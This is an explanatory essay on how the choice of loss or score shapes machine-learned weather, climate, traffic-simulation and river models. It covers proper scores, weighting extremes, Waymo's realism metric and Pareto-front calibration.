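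Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, show that a pointwise CRPS can fail to detect forecasts with the wrong wavelength. They simulated weather as a sine wave with a random starting point, and forecast it with eight-member ensembles of waves that also had random starting points but often the wrong wavelength. The average CRPS over 4,000 trials was the same for every wavelength, because the marginals were always perfect. At any fixed point, a randomly placed wave has the same distribution of heights whatever its wavelength.

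They then trained two versions of AIFS-CRPS. One used the pointwise loss throughout. The other switched, after the first stage of training, to a loss that splits each map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail and scores the two separately. In daily forecasts for 2019, the CRPS curves of the two versions coincided. But the version with the pointwise loss had too much small-scale variation, which appeared as wobbly contour lines on its pressure maps, and the other version was closer to the real atmosphere. The scores may have agreed partly because the researchers followed standard practice and computed them on a 1.5-degree grid, which is about six times coarser than the model's own and removes much of the fine detail.

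### Good joint forecasts from a marginal loss

A loss that doesn't determine the joint distribution doesn't necessarily produce a bad one. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained FGN, a Google DeepMind model, on the CRPS of each variable at each place. They compared it with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind ensemble model that learned the joint distribution directly. FGN had the better CRPS on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average.

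That result concerns the marginals, so they also tested quantities that depend on several places or variables at once. One test computed the CRPS of forecasts averaged over regions 120 to 3,828 km wide. In the flood example, this would expose the wrong joint risk, because the chance that both towns flood affects the spread of the average. FGN did 8.7% better than GenCast on this test. It also did 7.8% better on the difference in height between two pressure surfaces, which matters for tropical cyclones and which no part of its loss measured.

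The network's design probably explains this. Each step of an FGN forecast contains 87 million values, but all its randomness comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe at once, so the network can't vary one town independently of its neighbour. Alet and colleagues speculate that, with so little freedom, the easiest way to get all the marginals right is to get the dependence right too. They are clear that this isn't guaranteed. A separate model for each location could have a perfect CRPS everywhere and no spatial dependence.

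FGN has faults that the headline scores do not show. Some high-altitude humidity forecasts have a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh. The pattern appears mostly in variables that the loss weighted lightly. During development, one trained network also produced unstable forecasts, which the team discovered by examining how much variation the forecasts had at each wavelength. They discarded that network and trained another.

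The evidence for FGN is good, but it covers only the kinds of dependence the team tested. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) still lists the dependence between variables and places as the main challenge for models trained on the CRPS. FGN's success also can't show that the CRPS is a sufficient loss, because much of that success comes from a design choice outside the loss.

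### Realistic above 400 km

Learning the joint distribution directly doesn't settle whether there is one right loss either. *GenCast* (2023) describes a network that refines a field of random noise into a forecast. According to Alet and colleagues, this network was the first machine-learned model to clearly outperform the European Centre's ensemble.

Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology led a study of GenCast's forecasts for 2021. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about their work, says they split the energy of the wind near the jet stream by wavelength. At the scale of typhoons and large pressure systems, GenCast's ensemble spread much as the real atmosphere does. Below about 400 km, the ensemble looked like noise. The energy of the smallest features falls during a forecast in physics-based models, but it rose in GenCast.

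A second check supported the diagnosis. Any wind field splits into a rotating part and a part that spreads out or converges. The two normally differ in strength at these scales, but in GenCast they became equal, as they are in random noise. Kim suspects that the noise GenCast uses to build its forecasts has left a trace in them. A texture like static hid the sharp edges of the jet stream. The team found the same flat pattern in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS-ENS, the European Centre's machine-learned ensemble.

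*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast and AIFS-ENS with FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM-ENS. FourCastNet 3 is trained on a CRPS loss computed both on the map and on the map's component waves at every scale the model resolves. NeuralGCM-ENS is a hybrid that solves physical equations for large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest.

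| Model | Amount of small-scale energy | Change over the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast, AIFS-ENS | realistic | rises |
| FourCastNet 3 | realistic | stays about level |
| NeuralGCM-ENS | too low | falls, as in the physics-based ensemble |

FourCastNet 3's loss scored each scale separately. This gave the model about the right amount of energy at each scale, but the energy still did not move between scales as it should. A loss that compares forecast maps with real ones can make the maps look right without teaching the network the process that produces them.

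Chen and colleagues looked at a single starting date, over five days, on maps reduced to a 1-degree grid. That may be why they found GenCast's small-scale energy realistic in amount, while Kim and Yoon found it too flat. Still, both studies found that GenCast gained energy where the physics-based ensemble lost it, though one attributes the normal loss to dissipation and the other to a transfer to larger scales.

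The fault barely affects ordinary scores because small features carry so little energy. Chen and colleagues compare the models with a rule that energy is proportional to the cube of the wavelength, so a wave one-tenth as long has a thousandth of the energy. The fault may not matter to someone who wants tomorrow's average wind over a country, but it could matter a great deal to someone who predicts aircraft turbulence from sharp changes in wind.

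### When proper scores disagree

The CRPS is one of infinitely many proper scores. Another is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome. The true distribution has the best expected score under all of them.

Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that every proper score ranks two forecasters the same way if their models have the correct form, the parameters contain no estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. No weather or traffic simulator meets the first condition, and few meet the second.

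Patton simulated 10,000 daily stock returns in which large losses were more common than large gains. One forecaster fitted a normal distribution to the previous 100 returns. The other used those 100 returns as the forecast distribution, which can capture the lopsided shape but is noisier. The first forecaster had the better CRPS when all thresholds were weighted equally, but the second scored better when most of the weight was on large losses. Both versions of the score are strictly proper, and they favour different forecasters because the two forecasts have their errors in different parts of the distribution.

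The choice matters even more in tuning. For forecasts of a single number, the counterpart of a proper score is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true mean. Squared error is one such loss, and there are infinitely many others. Patton's example has an outcome equal to x² plus noise, where x has a mean and a variance of 1, and a modeller who wrongly assumes a straight line. Three losses, each of which would recover the correct curve if the model allowed it, give three different lines:

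| Value of x | True mean | Squared error (2x) | More weight on low forecasts (0.75 + x) | More weight on high forecasts (−3 + 4x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −0.25 | −7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3.75 | 9 |

The last line is exactly right at x = 3 but far off at x = −1. More data would not make the three lines agree, because they differ as a result of the model's shape. Similarly, when a simulator uses a simplified treatment of clouds, the loss determines which weather it gets right.

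Patton concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should name one loss in advance, so that forecasters can tune their imperfect models to it. He adds that averaging over several losses can hide that a forecaster is better on the one that matters. This is sensible for a central bank that wants an inflation forecast, but harder to apply to a simulator whose users want different things.

### Scoring only the disasters

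*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging a model only by the days on which floods, storms or crashes happened makes a proper scoring rule improper. Judging models this way seems natural because people care most about those events.

The experiment has 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal that a forecaster can know and noise that nobody can. The signal has a variance of 1/3 and the noise 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the signal and states the correct distribution around it. The uninformed forecaster always states the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knows the signal too but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

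| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist does by far the worst over all cases but beats the perfect forecaster on the largest 5% of outcomes. This is because extreme outcomes are usually partly bad luck, which nobody can forecast. When the outcome is 2, the signal averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecaster seems to have been 1.33 too low. The extremist averages 3.17 in those cases, which is closer to 2.

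In general, multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome changes the forecaster's best strategy. If the true density is g(y) and the weight is w(y), the best forecast is a density proportional to w(y)g(y). If the weight is zero on ordinary days, the best strategy is to always forecast a disaster.

Real forecasters have faced this kind of judgement. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a milder example, in which a shop runs out of strawberries by midday and someone asks whether the forecast had predicted the rush. Even a reliable forecast will usually look too low on such days.

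The remedy is to weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the squared errors in the stated probabilities only for high thresholds, but it includes every day, even those when nothing happened, so false alarms count. It is proper, and under it the extremist ranks last again, as the last column of the table shows. It is also safe to sort days by the forecast, for example by taking all the days on which a model gave a high chance of flooding and checking how often floods followed.

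However, the scores in the last column barely differ between the perfect forecaster (0.018) and the uninformed one (0.019). In several of their simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were no better at identifying the correct forecast than tests based on unweighted scores, and sometimes worse. Extremes are rare, so concentrating on them discards most of the evidence. The dilemma is also mild where the weather is highly predictable, because luck plays a small part.

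### A few days against several decades

Weather models train on errors over hours or days. AIFS-CRPS, for example, never trains on forecasts longer than 72 hours. A climate model has to produce the right averages, variability and trends over decades, and Beucler and colleagues warn that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a smaller climate bias. Most machine-learned climate models still train on losses that cover a few days.

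A model with a better one-day forecast score can have a worse long-run climate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that 99% of any departure from the sea's normal temperature remains the next day, and that random daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The best possible one-day forecast then has a mean squared error of 0.01. A model with a warm bias of 0.01 degrees per day has an error of 0.0101, which is only 1% higher. But if that model runs freely, the bias accumulates until the daily loss of heat balances it, when the sea is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 degree too warm. A second model with no bias but 2% more squared error from other causes would score worse on one-day forecasts and have the right climate.

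Physics-based models have a version of this problem too. The climate scientist Isaac Held (2015), in *How (not) to evaluate climate models*, thinks it is probably the main reason many climate models get the global average temperature wrong. Modellers tune the clouds in fairly short runs, the model drifts when it later runs for centuries, and repeating the tuning with runs that long may take too much computing time.

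Short forecasts can still expose some climate errors. Beucler and colleagues describe how the developers of CliMA, a hybrid climate model, tested it on forecasts of about 40 days or less. Starting the model without a proper map of sea ice produced errors in polar temperature and pressure that lasted beyond the first week. The tests also revealed faults in the stratosphere, and many of the resulting corrections stayed in later versions of the model. But short forecasts reveal only errors that grow quickly enough to stand out from the weather. They also provide little information about how the climate responds to more carbon dioxide. In AIMIP, a comparison of machine-learned climate models, some models underestimated the warming since 1979 even when given the observed sea temperatures.

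Training directly on decades of climate statistics would address the mismatch, but there is little data to train on. The observations cover only one history, in which greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences changed together, so a network could reproduce that history and still attribute the warming to the wrong cause.

### Who sets the weights?

Even with the time scale settled, the loss has to combine quantities in different units. There is no natural way to compare an error of 1 degree with one of 1 metre per second or 1 hectopascal. Developers usually divide each variable by its typical variation and then apply weights they choose.

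These weights can differ widely. In the finer version of AIFS-CRPS, the weight of a variable above the surface is proportional to the air pressure at its level. A scaled temperature error at 50 hPa, in the stratosphere, therefore counts one-twentieth as much as one of the same size near the ground. The coarser version has a minimum weight of 0.2, which makes the ratio one-fifth. Alet and colleagues halved the weight on the height of pressure surfaces because their larger models were overfitting.

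All of these choices are proper, because any sum of proper scores with positive weights is proper. Propriety is therefore no basis for choosing between a weight of one-twentieth and one of one-fifth. A model that could represent the atmosphere perfectly would reach the same optimum with either weight, but the weights influence where an imperfect model makes its errors.

Users would choose different weights as well. Google Research's *WeatherBench 2*, a public comparison of weather models, states at the start of its scorecards that no single metric measures forecast performance, since one person may worry about wind gusts and another about average temperature. It then presents a short list of headline scores and warns that they leave out some important aspects of a good forecast.

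Held argues that the disagreement arises because models are not close enough to nature. If they were, the same changes would improve every metric, so it would not matter which one modellers used. When a change improves simulated rainfall over the Amazon but worsens it over Africa, the conflict is a sign of how far the model is from a satisfactory simulation. Patton's theorem is a similar result for proper scores, which agree when the models are correct.

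Held's reasoning applies only to metrics on which a perfect simulator would score best. Some metrics don't meet this condition. For example, a single run of a perfect simulator has a higher squared error than a blurred average.

For existing models, Held suggests choosing metrics to suit the question being studied. He would give more weight to an error in sea ice than to one in the global average temperature, because too much ice in the wrong place distorts how the model responds to warming. A bias doesn't have to be smaller than the change one wants to predict. If it did, studying the effect of a 1% rise in carbon dioxide would require a model whose average temperature is correct to about 0.01 degrees, which Held finds absurd.

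He thinks the most promising approach is to look across many models for a metric that correlates with the projection of interest. If the models that best reproduce some feature of today's climate also predict a drier Sahel, and there is a physical reason for the connection, then that feature is worth scoring. Bias in global average temperature doesn't qualify, because it has almost no correlation with how much the models warm. But a metric that is useful for Sahel rainfall may be useless for Arctic sea ice, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give each when the same simulator is used for both.

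## What happens when a traffic simulator is trained on its own leaderboard score?

In a public competition, the organisers choose the score's weights for all entrants. In 2023, the self-driving car company Waymo launched the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which ranks traffic simulators by a composite score with published weights. Two research groups have since trained simulators directly on that score.

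Developers test self-driving cars in simulated traffic because dangerous situations are rare on real roads. They need more than replayed recordings because recorded cars can't react when the test car does something new. An entry in the challenge gets 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and a detailed map, and must simulate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. Each version includes the movements of every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, up to 128 of them, in steps of a tenth of a second. The test set has about 45,000 scenes. The score covers only the car that made the recording and up to eight other road users.

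### How the realism score works

The composite score, officially the realism meta-metric, compares the simulated futures with the recording on ten features. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give the weights for 2025:

| Group | Features and weights |
|---|---|
| Motion | speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration (0.05 each) |
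| Interaction | collision (0.25), distance to the nearest road user (0.10), time to collision (0.10) |
| Map | leaving the road (0.25), distance to the road edge (0.05), running a red light (0.05) |

Collisions and leaving the road make up half the score, and the other eight features share the rest. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the formula as a weighted sum over the features:

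realism score = Σ w · (geometric mean of P).

Here w is the feature's weight, and P is the probability that the simulated futures give to what the recorded road user did. For a car's speed, the simulated speeds from all 32 futures and all time steps are pooled and sorted into 20 bins, and P is the share in the same bin as the recorded speed.

Suppose a recorded car drives at 10 metres per second for four seconds and at 5 for the other four. If the simulated car spends half its time at each speed, P is always 0.5, and so is the geometric mean. If it spends 80% of its time at the higher speed, P is 0.8 for half the recording and 0.2 for the other half, so the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. An exact copy of the recording would also get 0.5, so a total of 1 is impossible. Ahmadi and colleagues scored the recordings as if they were simulations and got a total of 0.829.

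Pooling the time steps discards the timing. This is deliberate, because otherwise a simulated car that brakes a second late would be penalized twice, once for not braking when the real car did and once for braking when the real car didn't. But braking after a crossing then scores the same as braking before it.

The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average logarithm of P, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. That score is proper, so the best-scoring histogram for any given recording is the recorded one, including any errors in the recording.

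Collisions and leaving the road count at most once per future. If a recorded car has no collision and its simulated counterpart collides in one future out of 32, P is 31/32, or 0.97.

### Turning the score into a reward

Both groups started from SMART, a network that predicts traffic much as a language model predicts text. It has a vocabulary of short movements and predicts each road user's next movement from the scene so far. SMART learns by imitation, so training raises the probability of the movement the recorded road user made. In a second round of imitation, the network continues from its own predicted movements and trains on whichever of its likely next movements stays closest to the recording, which teaches it to recover from its own small errors.

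The loss in both rounds is different from the realism score. A collision either happens or doesn't, so training can't follow the slope of the realism score as it follows the slope of a squared error. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a number for each attempt. Pei and colleagues used it to build SMART-R1:

1. The network simulates complete futures for a recorded scene.
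2. The challenge's official scoring method gives their realism score, r.
3. The program subtracts 0.77, which is about what the network already achieves. A score of 0.80 becomes +0.03, and a score of 0.74 becomes −0.03.
4. Training makes the movements in those futures more likely if the result is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

A penalty discourages the network from drifting away from its original behaviour. In effect, training maximises

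(r − 0.77) − 0.04 · KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the movements have moved from those before reward training. It is zero while nothing has changed. Without the penalty, the network could adopt any behaviour that happens to suit the histograms, even if nobody drives that way. With it, a departure from imitated driving has to earn enough reward to pay for itself. After reward training, SMART-R1 goes through another round of imitation, which pulls it back towards the recordings.

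Another difficulty is that one score for a whole set of futures gives little information about which of them were good. RLFTSim, a method by Ahmadi and colleagues, addresses this by recalculating the score with each future left out in turn. Suppose there are four futures, and the scores without the first, second, third and fourth are 0.76, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.80. Each future's reward is the average of these scores, 0.78, minus the score without that future, so the rewards are +0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02. The first future gets a positive reward because the set scores lower without it. An unusual manoeuvre can also earn a reward if the recorded driver made it and the other futures missed it.

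The paper proves that, on average, these rewards push the network towards a higher expected realism score for a set with one fewer future. The variance of the rewards also falls with the square of the number of futures, which makes training more stable. RLFTSim also has a drift penalty whose strength adjusts automatically during training.

### What a gain of 0.0006 can show

Pei and colleagues tested several versions of their method on 2% of the validation scenes to find out which parts mattered. They also measured displacement error, the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 futures. The leaderboard shows this error, but it doesn't count towards the realism score.

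| Training after the first round of imitation | Realism score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 | 1.4335 |
| Second round of imitation | 0.7734 | 1.3982 |
| The same, then reward training | 0.7740 | 1.4216 |
| The same, then reward training and more imitation | 0.7746 | 1.4194 |
| The same, then more imitation without reward training | 0.7730 | 1.4188 |

Reward training raised the realism score by 0.0006 and worsened the displacement error by 0.023 metres. The reward may not have caused the larger error, even though the pattern resembles metric gaming. A network that received extra imitation training and no reward had almost the same displacement error, as the last row of the table shows.

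Both changes are also within the noise. Ahmadi and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.00033 for a realism score averaged over the 44,097 validation scenes. On a fiftieth of the scenes, it would be about seven times as large, at 0.0023, or four times the gain. The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.03 metres for displacement error. Comparing two models on the same scenes removes some of this noise, because a difficult scene lowers both scores. Pei and colleagues also say that earlier work reached the same conclusions on the small subset as on the full set. Still, another of their tests suggests caution, because a drift penalty ten times as strong should have kept the network close to its starting score of 0.7734, but it scored 0.7724.

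Training on a score doesn't always improve it. Pei and colleagues also tried PPO, DPO and GRPO, three standard algorithms for fine-tuning language models, and all three lowered the realism score, from 0.7734 to 0.7611, 0.7682 and 0.7701 respectively. Displacement error also rose. The researchers attribute the PPO result to unstable training, and the DPO and GRPO results to bias from the sampled futures.

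The evidence for RLFTSim is stronger because it comes from the full validation set. Its realism score rose from 0.7804 to 0.7830, a highly significant gain in a test that compared the models scene by scene. The displacement error again got slightly worse, rising from 1.302 to 1.315. But rewarding the network for a low displacement error also made it worse, raising it to 1.320. This may be because the futures became more alike. In a smaller test of RLFTSim, the average future moved closer to the recorded path while the closest one moved slightly further away.

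SMART-R1 took first place on the public leaderboard with a score of 0.7858. It also had the lowest displacement error, 1.2885, among the entries that Pei and colleagues list, so these results show no sign of a trade-off between score and displacement error. The same network without reward training scored 0.7846. With 45,000 test scenes, that gap of 0.0012 is probably more than sampling noise. SMART-R1's lead over the runner-up, TrajTok, was only 0.0006, which is weaker evidence of a real difference. Neither comparison accounts for variation between training runs.

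A gain of 0.0012 is small even if it is real. In PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, an open-source reimplementation, random driving scores about 0.49 and an exact copy of the recordings scores 0.83. The gain from reward training is therefore about 0.35% of the gap between them.

In the published sub-scores, SMART-R1's score for leaving the road rose from 0.9524 to 0.9554. With a weight of 0.25, that rise accounts for about 60% of the total improvement, while collisions account for about 14%. A higher score for leaving the road means only that the simulation agrees more closely with the recordings about who leaves it, though Pei and colleagues interpret these results as progress on safety.

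### When the recording is wrong

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked how reliable the recordings are. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The dataset consists of ordinary driving, so the collisions are almost certainly errors in the data.

Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical driver that follows the recorded paths exactly but never collides or leaves the road. This meant setting every collision and off-road indicator to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. The driver scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The ranking is approximate because the leaderboard uses different scenes.

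Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, cite this result as 0.72, compared with 0.82 for a driver who reproduces the recorded collisions. Cornelisse's text, however, gives 0.82 as the highest possible score on a separate set of scenes that contain no collisions or off-road driving. The comparison still holds because the recordings score about the same on ordinary scenes. Ahmadi and colleagues found 0.829, and PufferDrive gives 0.833 for a set of 10,000 scenes.

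The faultless driver loses so many points because the collision score is a geometric mean across road users. Suppose the scoring program assigns a probability of 0.001 to anything that never happens in the 32 futures. If the recording falsely shows a collision for one of nine road users, and the simulation never does, the collision score for the whole scene is 0.001^(1/9), or 0.46, even if the simulation is perfect for the other eight. A false collision in one simulated future lowers the score far less, as the earlier figure of 0.97 shows. A simulator can therefore score higher by sending a few of its cars off the road wherever the recorded car might have left it.

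On a fifth of the validation scenes, Ahmadi and colleagues compared models trained on the realism score with models trained using a simple penalty for collisions and leaving the road.

| Reward | Realism score | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
| Avoiding both faults | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |

Training on the realism score reduced collisions by a fifth. Penalizing collisions and off-road driving directly reduced off-road driving further, but it did not improve the realism score, which fell from 0.7804 to 0.7786 on the full validation set. Nearly all of that drop came from the map features, even though cars left the road less often in the smaller test. The score probably fell because roughly one recorded trajectory in six leaves the road, so staying on it more often matches the recordings less closely.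 The network may also have learned an unnatural way of staying on the road, since its displacement error was the worst of all the versions.

Two other experiments fit this explanation. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used simple rules to steer a simulator away from bad movements. Collisions fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7611. Li and colleagues added safety constraints to a simulator called VBD and tested it on 400 scenes, after screening the recordings for collisions and off-road driving. The realism score rose from 0.723 to 0.730. This comparison is only suggestive, because the methods differ and the rules in the first experiment also made the motion less natural.

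Li and colleagues use a different headline score, the share of scenes with no collisions, off-road driving or physically impossible motion. But their method enforces much the same conditions while generating scenes, so they too are tuning to their own score. On nuPlan, another driving dataset, 72.3% of their generated scenes passed, compared with 71.7% of the real recordings.

Some flaws would remain even if every label were correct. Wang and colleagues describe a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car can't see. The recording shows a car stopping for no visible reason. A simulator trained on many such scenes may learn to make cars stop for no reason, and doing so will raise its realism score.

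*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulator by self-play, in which copies of one network drive among each other and learn from rewards. An imitation model keeps the driving close to human habits. In one scene, the recorded car turns into a parking lot while the simulated car drives straight on. The simulated car gets a low map score even though it never leaves the road. Chang and colleagues consider the score misleading because both choices are reasonable.

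This objection is weaker than the one about false collisions, which no mixture of plausible driving can match. If some drivers turn and others don't, a good simulator should produce both in its 32 futures, and the right mixture will score well over many scenes.

### Better drivers with lower scores

In Chang and colleagues' comparison, the imitation model scored higher on realism than SPACeR, 0.766 against 0.741, but they report that SPACeR collided and left the road less often. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 10,000 held-out scenes. In each scene, one simulated car drove toward a destination among replayed human traffic. A trip succeeded if the car arrived without colliding or leaving the road.

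| Model | Successful trips | Collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, fine-tuned by imitation on the full dataset | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Self-play without human data | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

On PufferDrive's version of the benchmark, the fine-tuned SMART scores 0.805 for realism and a basic self-play model scores 0.737. The self-play models in the two sources may not be identical, but the realism ranking is the reverse of the ranking by successful trips.

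Errors in the recordings don't explain this reversal, because PufferDrive's figures come from 229 scenes chosen to be free of collisions and off-road driving. Most of the gap comes from the motion features, where SMART scores 0.534 and self-play scores 0.319. Self-play cars accelerate and turn in ways that people don't, which rightly lowers their realism score.

The success rate in the first column is also biased toward the self-play models. Cornelisse and colleagues trained them on almost exactly that measure, rewarding them for reaching the destination and penalizing them for collisions and leaving the road, while SMART was trained only to imitate.

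Pure self-play, however, caused more at-fault collisions than SMART did, probably because its cars had learned habits that don't suit human traffic, such as squeezing through narrow gaps. Half an hour of human driving data reduced the rate to a third. Human-like driving therefore contributes to safety, even though the model with the highest realism score was not the safest.

### Likeness is what the challenge set out to measure

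Defenders of the benchmark can reply that it was meant to test whether simulated behaviour has the same distribution as recorded behaviour, not whether that behaviour is safe. Cornelisse acknowledges that its creators presented it this way. A self-driving car has to cope with people who make mistakes, so a simulator full of faultless drivers would be too easy a test for it. If people really do leave the road in 16% of cases, a simulator in which they never do should score lower.

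This is a good answer to anyone who uses the realism score to choose a driver, but it doesn't excuse the false collisions, because a simulator that reproduces them is less like real traffic. Cornelisse adds that engineers need to diagnose what is wrong with a simulator, which is difficult when very different failures get the same score. In one of Cornelisse's tests, adding a collision to each of the 32 futures lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding the same number of collisions to a single future barely changed it.

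The organisers revise the score every year and may change its features, formulas or weights. In 2025 they added the feature for red lights, which the previous version had ignored, and began measuring time to collision only for vehicles. Such revisions can close gaps that developers might exploit, but they also make results harder to compare. For example, Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for RLFTSim, while Pei and colleagues list it at 0.7844. The scores differ partly because Ahmadi and colleagues gave every model a perfect score for red lights so that they could include older entries. For a model like SMART, this adds about 0.001, which is more than SMART-R1's lead over the runner-up.

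None of the 2025 changes corrected the recordings. The challenge already publishes all its sub-scores, and Pei and colleagues report every one of them for SMART-R1, so nobody hid an unfavourable number. But all ten features and displacement error compare the simulation with the same recordings. When a misplaced car in a recording creates a false collision, it affects the collision score and also distorts the distance to its neighbours and the time to collision. These scores can therefore agree and all be wrong, and an eleventh feature computed from the same recordings could share the error. Cornelisse found the problem by counting collisions in the recordings themselves, a count the leaderboard doesn't include.

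## Does optimising several metrics at once avoid the problem?

Developers could keep the scores separate and search for models that do well on all of them, instead of training on one composite score as the two traffic groups did. This exposes some gains that don't reflect a better model, such as a lower squared error that comes from damping, because the loss of activity shows up in a separate score.

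### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about those metrics has no reason to use the dominated model. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other available model dominates. Switching from one model on the front to another improves some metric and worsens another.

Take three models with errors on two metrics:

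| Model | First error | Second error | Average | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

None dominates another, so all three are on the front. Now suppose a developer combines the errors, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. The totals are

A: 4 − 3w
B: 3
C: 1 + 3w.

B beats A only if w is below 1/3, and it beats C only if w is above 2/3. No weight meets both conditions, so a developer who tries every weighting will never pick B. Yet B is the only model with no error above 3, which may be what a user wants. The developer could find B by capping the first error at 3.5 and then minimising the second.

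The shape of the front prevents B from winning at any w, because B lies on the higher-error side of the straight line from A to C. If B's errors were (2, 2), it would win for any w between 1/3 and 2/3. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises the same problem for language models and proposes changing the weights during training.

One defence of weighted sums is that users who can switch between models don't need B. If both errors are averages over many days, using A on half the days and C on the other half gives 2.5 on both metrics, which beats B. This defence doesn't apply to a climate modeller who needs one consistent simulation of a century and so can't switch.

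### Calibrating a river model to three measures

Gupta, Sorooshian and Yapo (1998), in *Toward improved calibration of hydrologic models*, argued that calibrating a river model always involves several objectives, even when the model predicts only flow. The error in the simulated flow varies from day to day, and there is no neutral way to combine the daily errors into one number. More than two decades of research had not shown any one measure to be best.

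Their example was the Leaf River in Mississippi, simulated with the US National Weather Service's Sacramento model. The version with the lowest RMSE matched the early part of a four-month record extremely well but overestimated the later flow. A second version, calibrated with a metric that allows for measurement errors of varying size, underestimated the early flow but matched the later flow well. The model simplifies the river basin, so improving its fit to one part of the record can worsen its fit to another.

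In 1992, the hydrologists Keith Beven and Andrew Binley had described a related difficulty they called equifinality, in which many parameter sets fit the observations about equally well, so the data cannot show which one is correct. Their method keeps every set whose fit passes a threshold the modeller chooses. Gupta and colleagues' argument differs because the parameter sets on a Pareto front fit different features of the record well. Even with perfect measurements, the front would shrink to a single point only if the model were also perfect.

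Gupta and colleagues calibrated 13 parameters for the Leaf River on eight years of data. They first computed nine measures that the Weather Service used for each of 500 random parameter sets. Seven of the measures were so strongly correlated that they seemed to measure much the same thing. For example, the RMSE and the error in monthly volume had a correlation of 0.99. The researchers therefore kept only three measures: the RMSE, the average error, and the number of times the error changed sign. If the error rarely changes sign, the simulation stays too high or too low for long periods.

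Yapo, Gupta and Sorooshian (1998), in *Multi-objective global optimization for hydrologic models*, describe the search method:

1. The program draws random parameter sets, 500 in the Leaf River study, and runs the model with each.
2. It gives rank 1 to the sets that no other set dominates, removes them, gives rank 2 to the undominated sets among the rest, and so on.
3. It replaces the worst-ranked sets with new ones, using the better sets as a guide.
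4. It repeats this until none of the sets dominates another.

Finding 500 models together took 25,702 model runs. Searching for the best model under a single set of weights takes 5,000 to 10,000 runs, so finding 500 one at a time would have taken at least 2.5 million.

The 500 simulations agreed closely with each other and with the observations at medium and high flows. They spread apart as the river fell after a flood, and in places the observed flow lay outside their range. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model was good enough for flood forecasting, its intended use, but might need a better structure for work that depends on low flows, such as predicting stream chemistry. A single best-fitting simulation would have shown this weakness much less clearly.

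### More metrics, fewer losers

The front did not show which of the 500 parameter sets to use. To get a single flow forecast, someone has to decide how much each measure matters, and Gupta and colleagues accept that this choice is subjective.

The choice gets harder as the list of metrics grows. Suppose 100 models receive random scores on metrics that have nothing to do with each other. The chance that one given model beats another on every metric is 1/4 with two metrics and 1/1,024 with ten, so dominance soon becomes rare:

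| Number of metrics | Average number of the 100 models on the front |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

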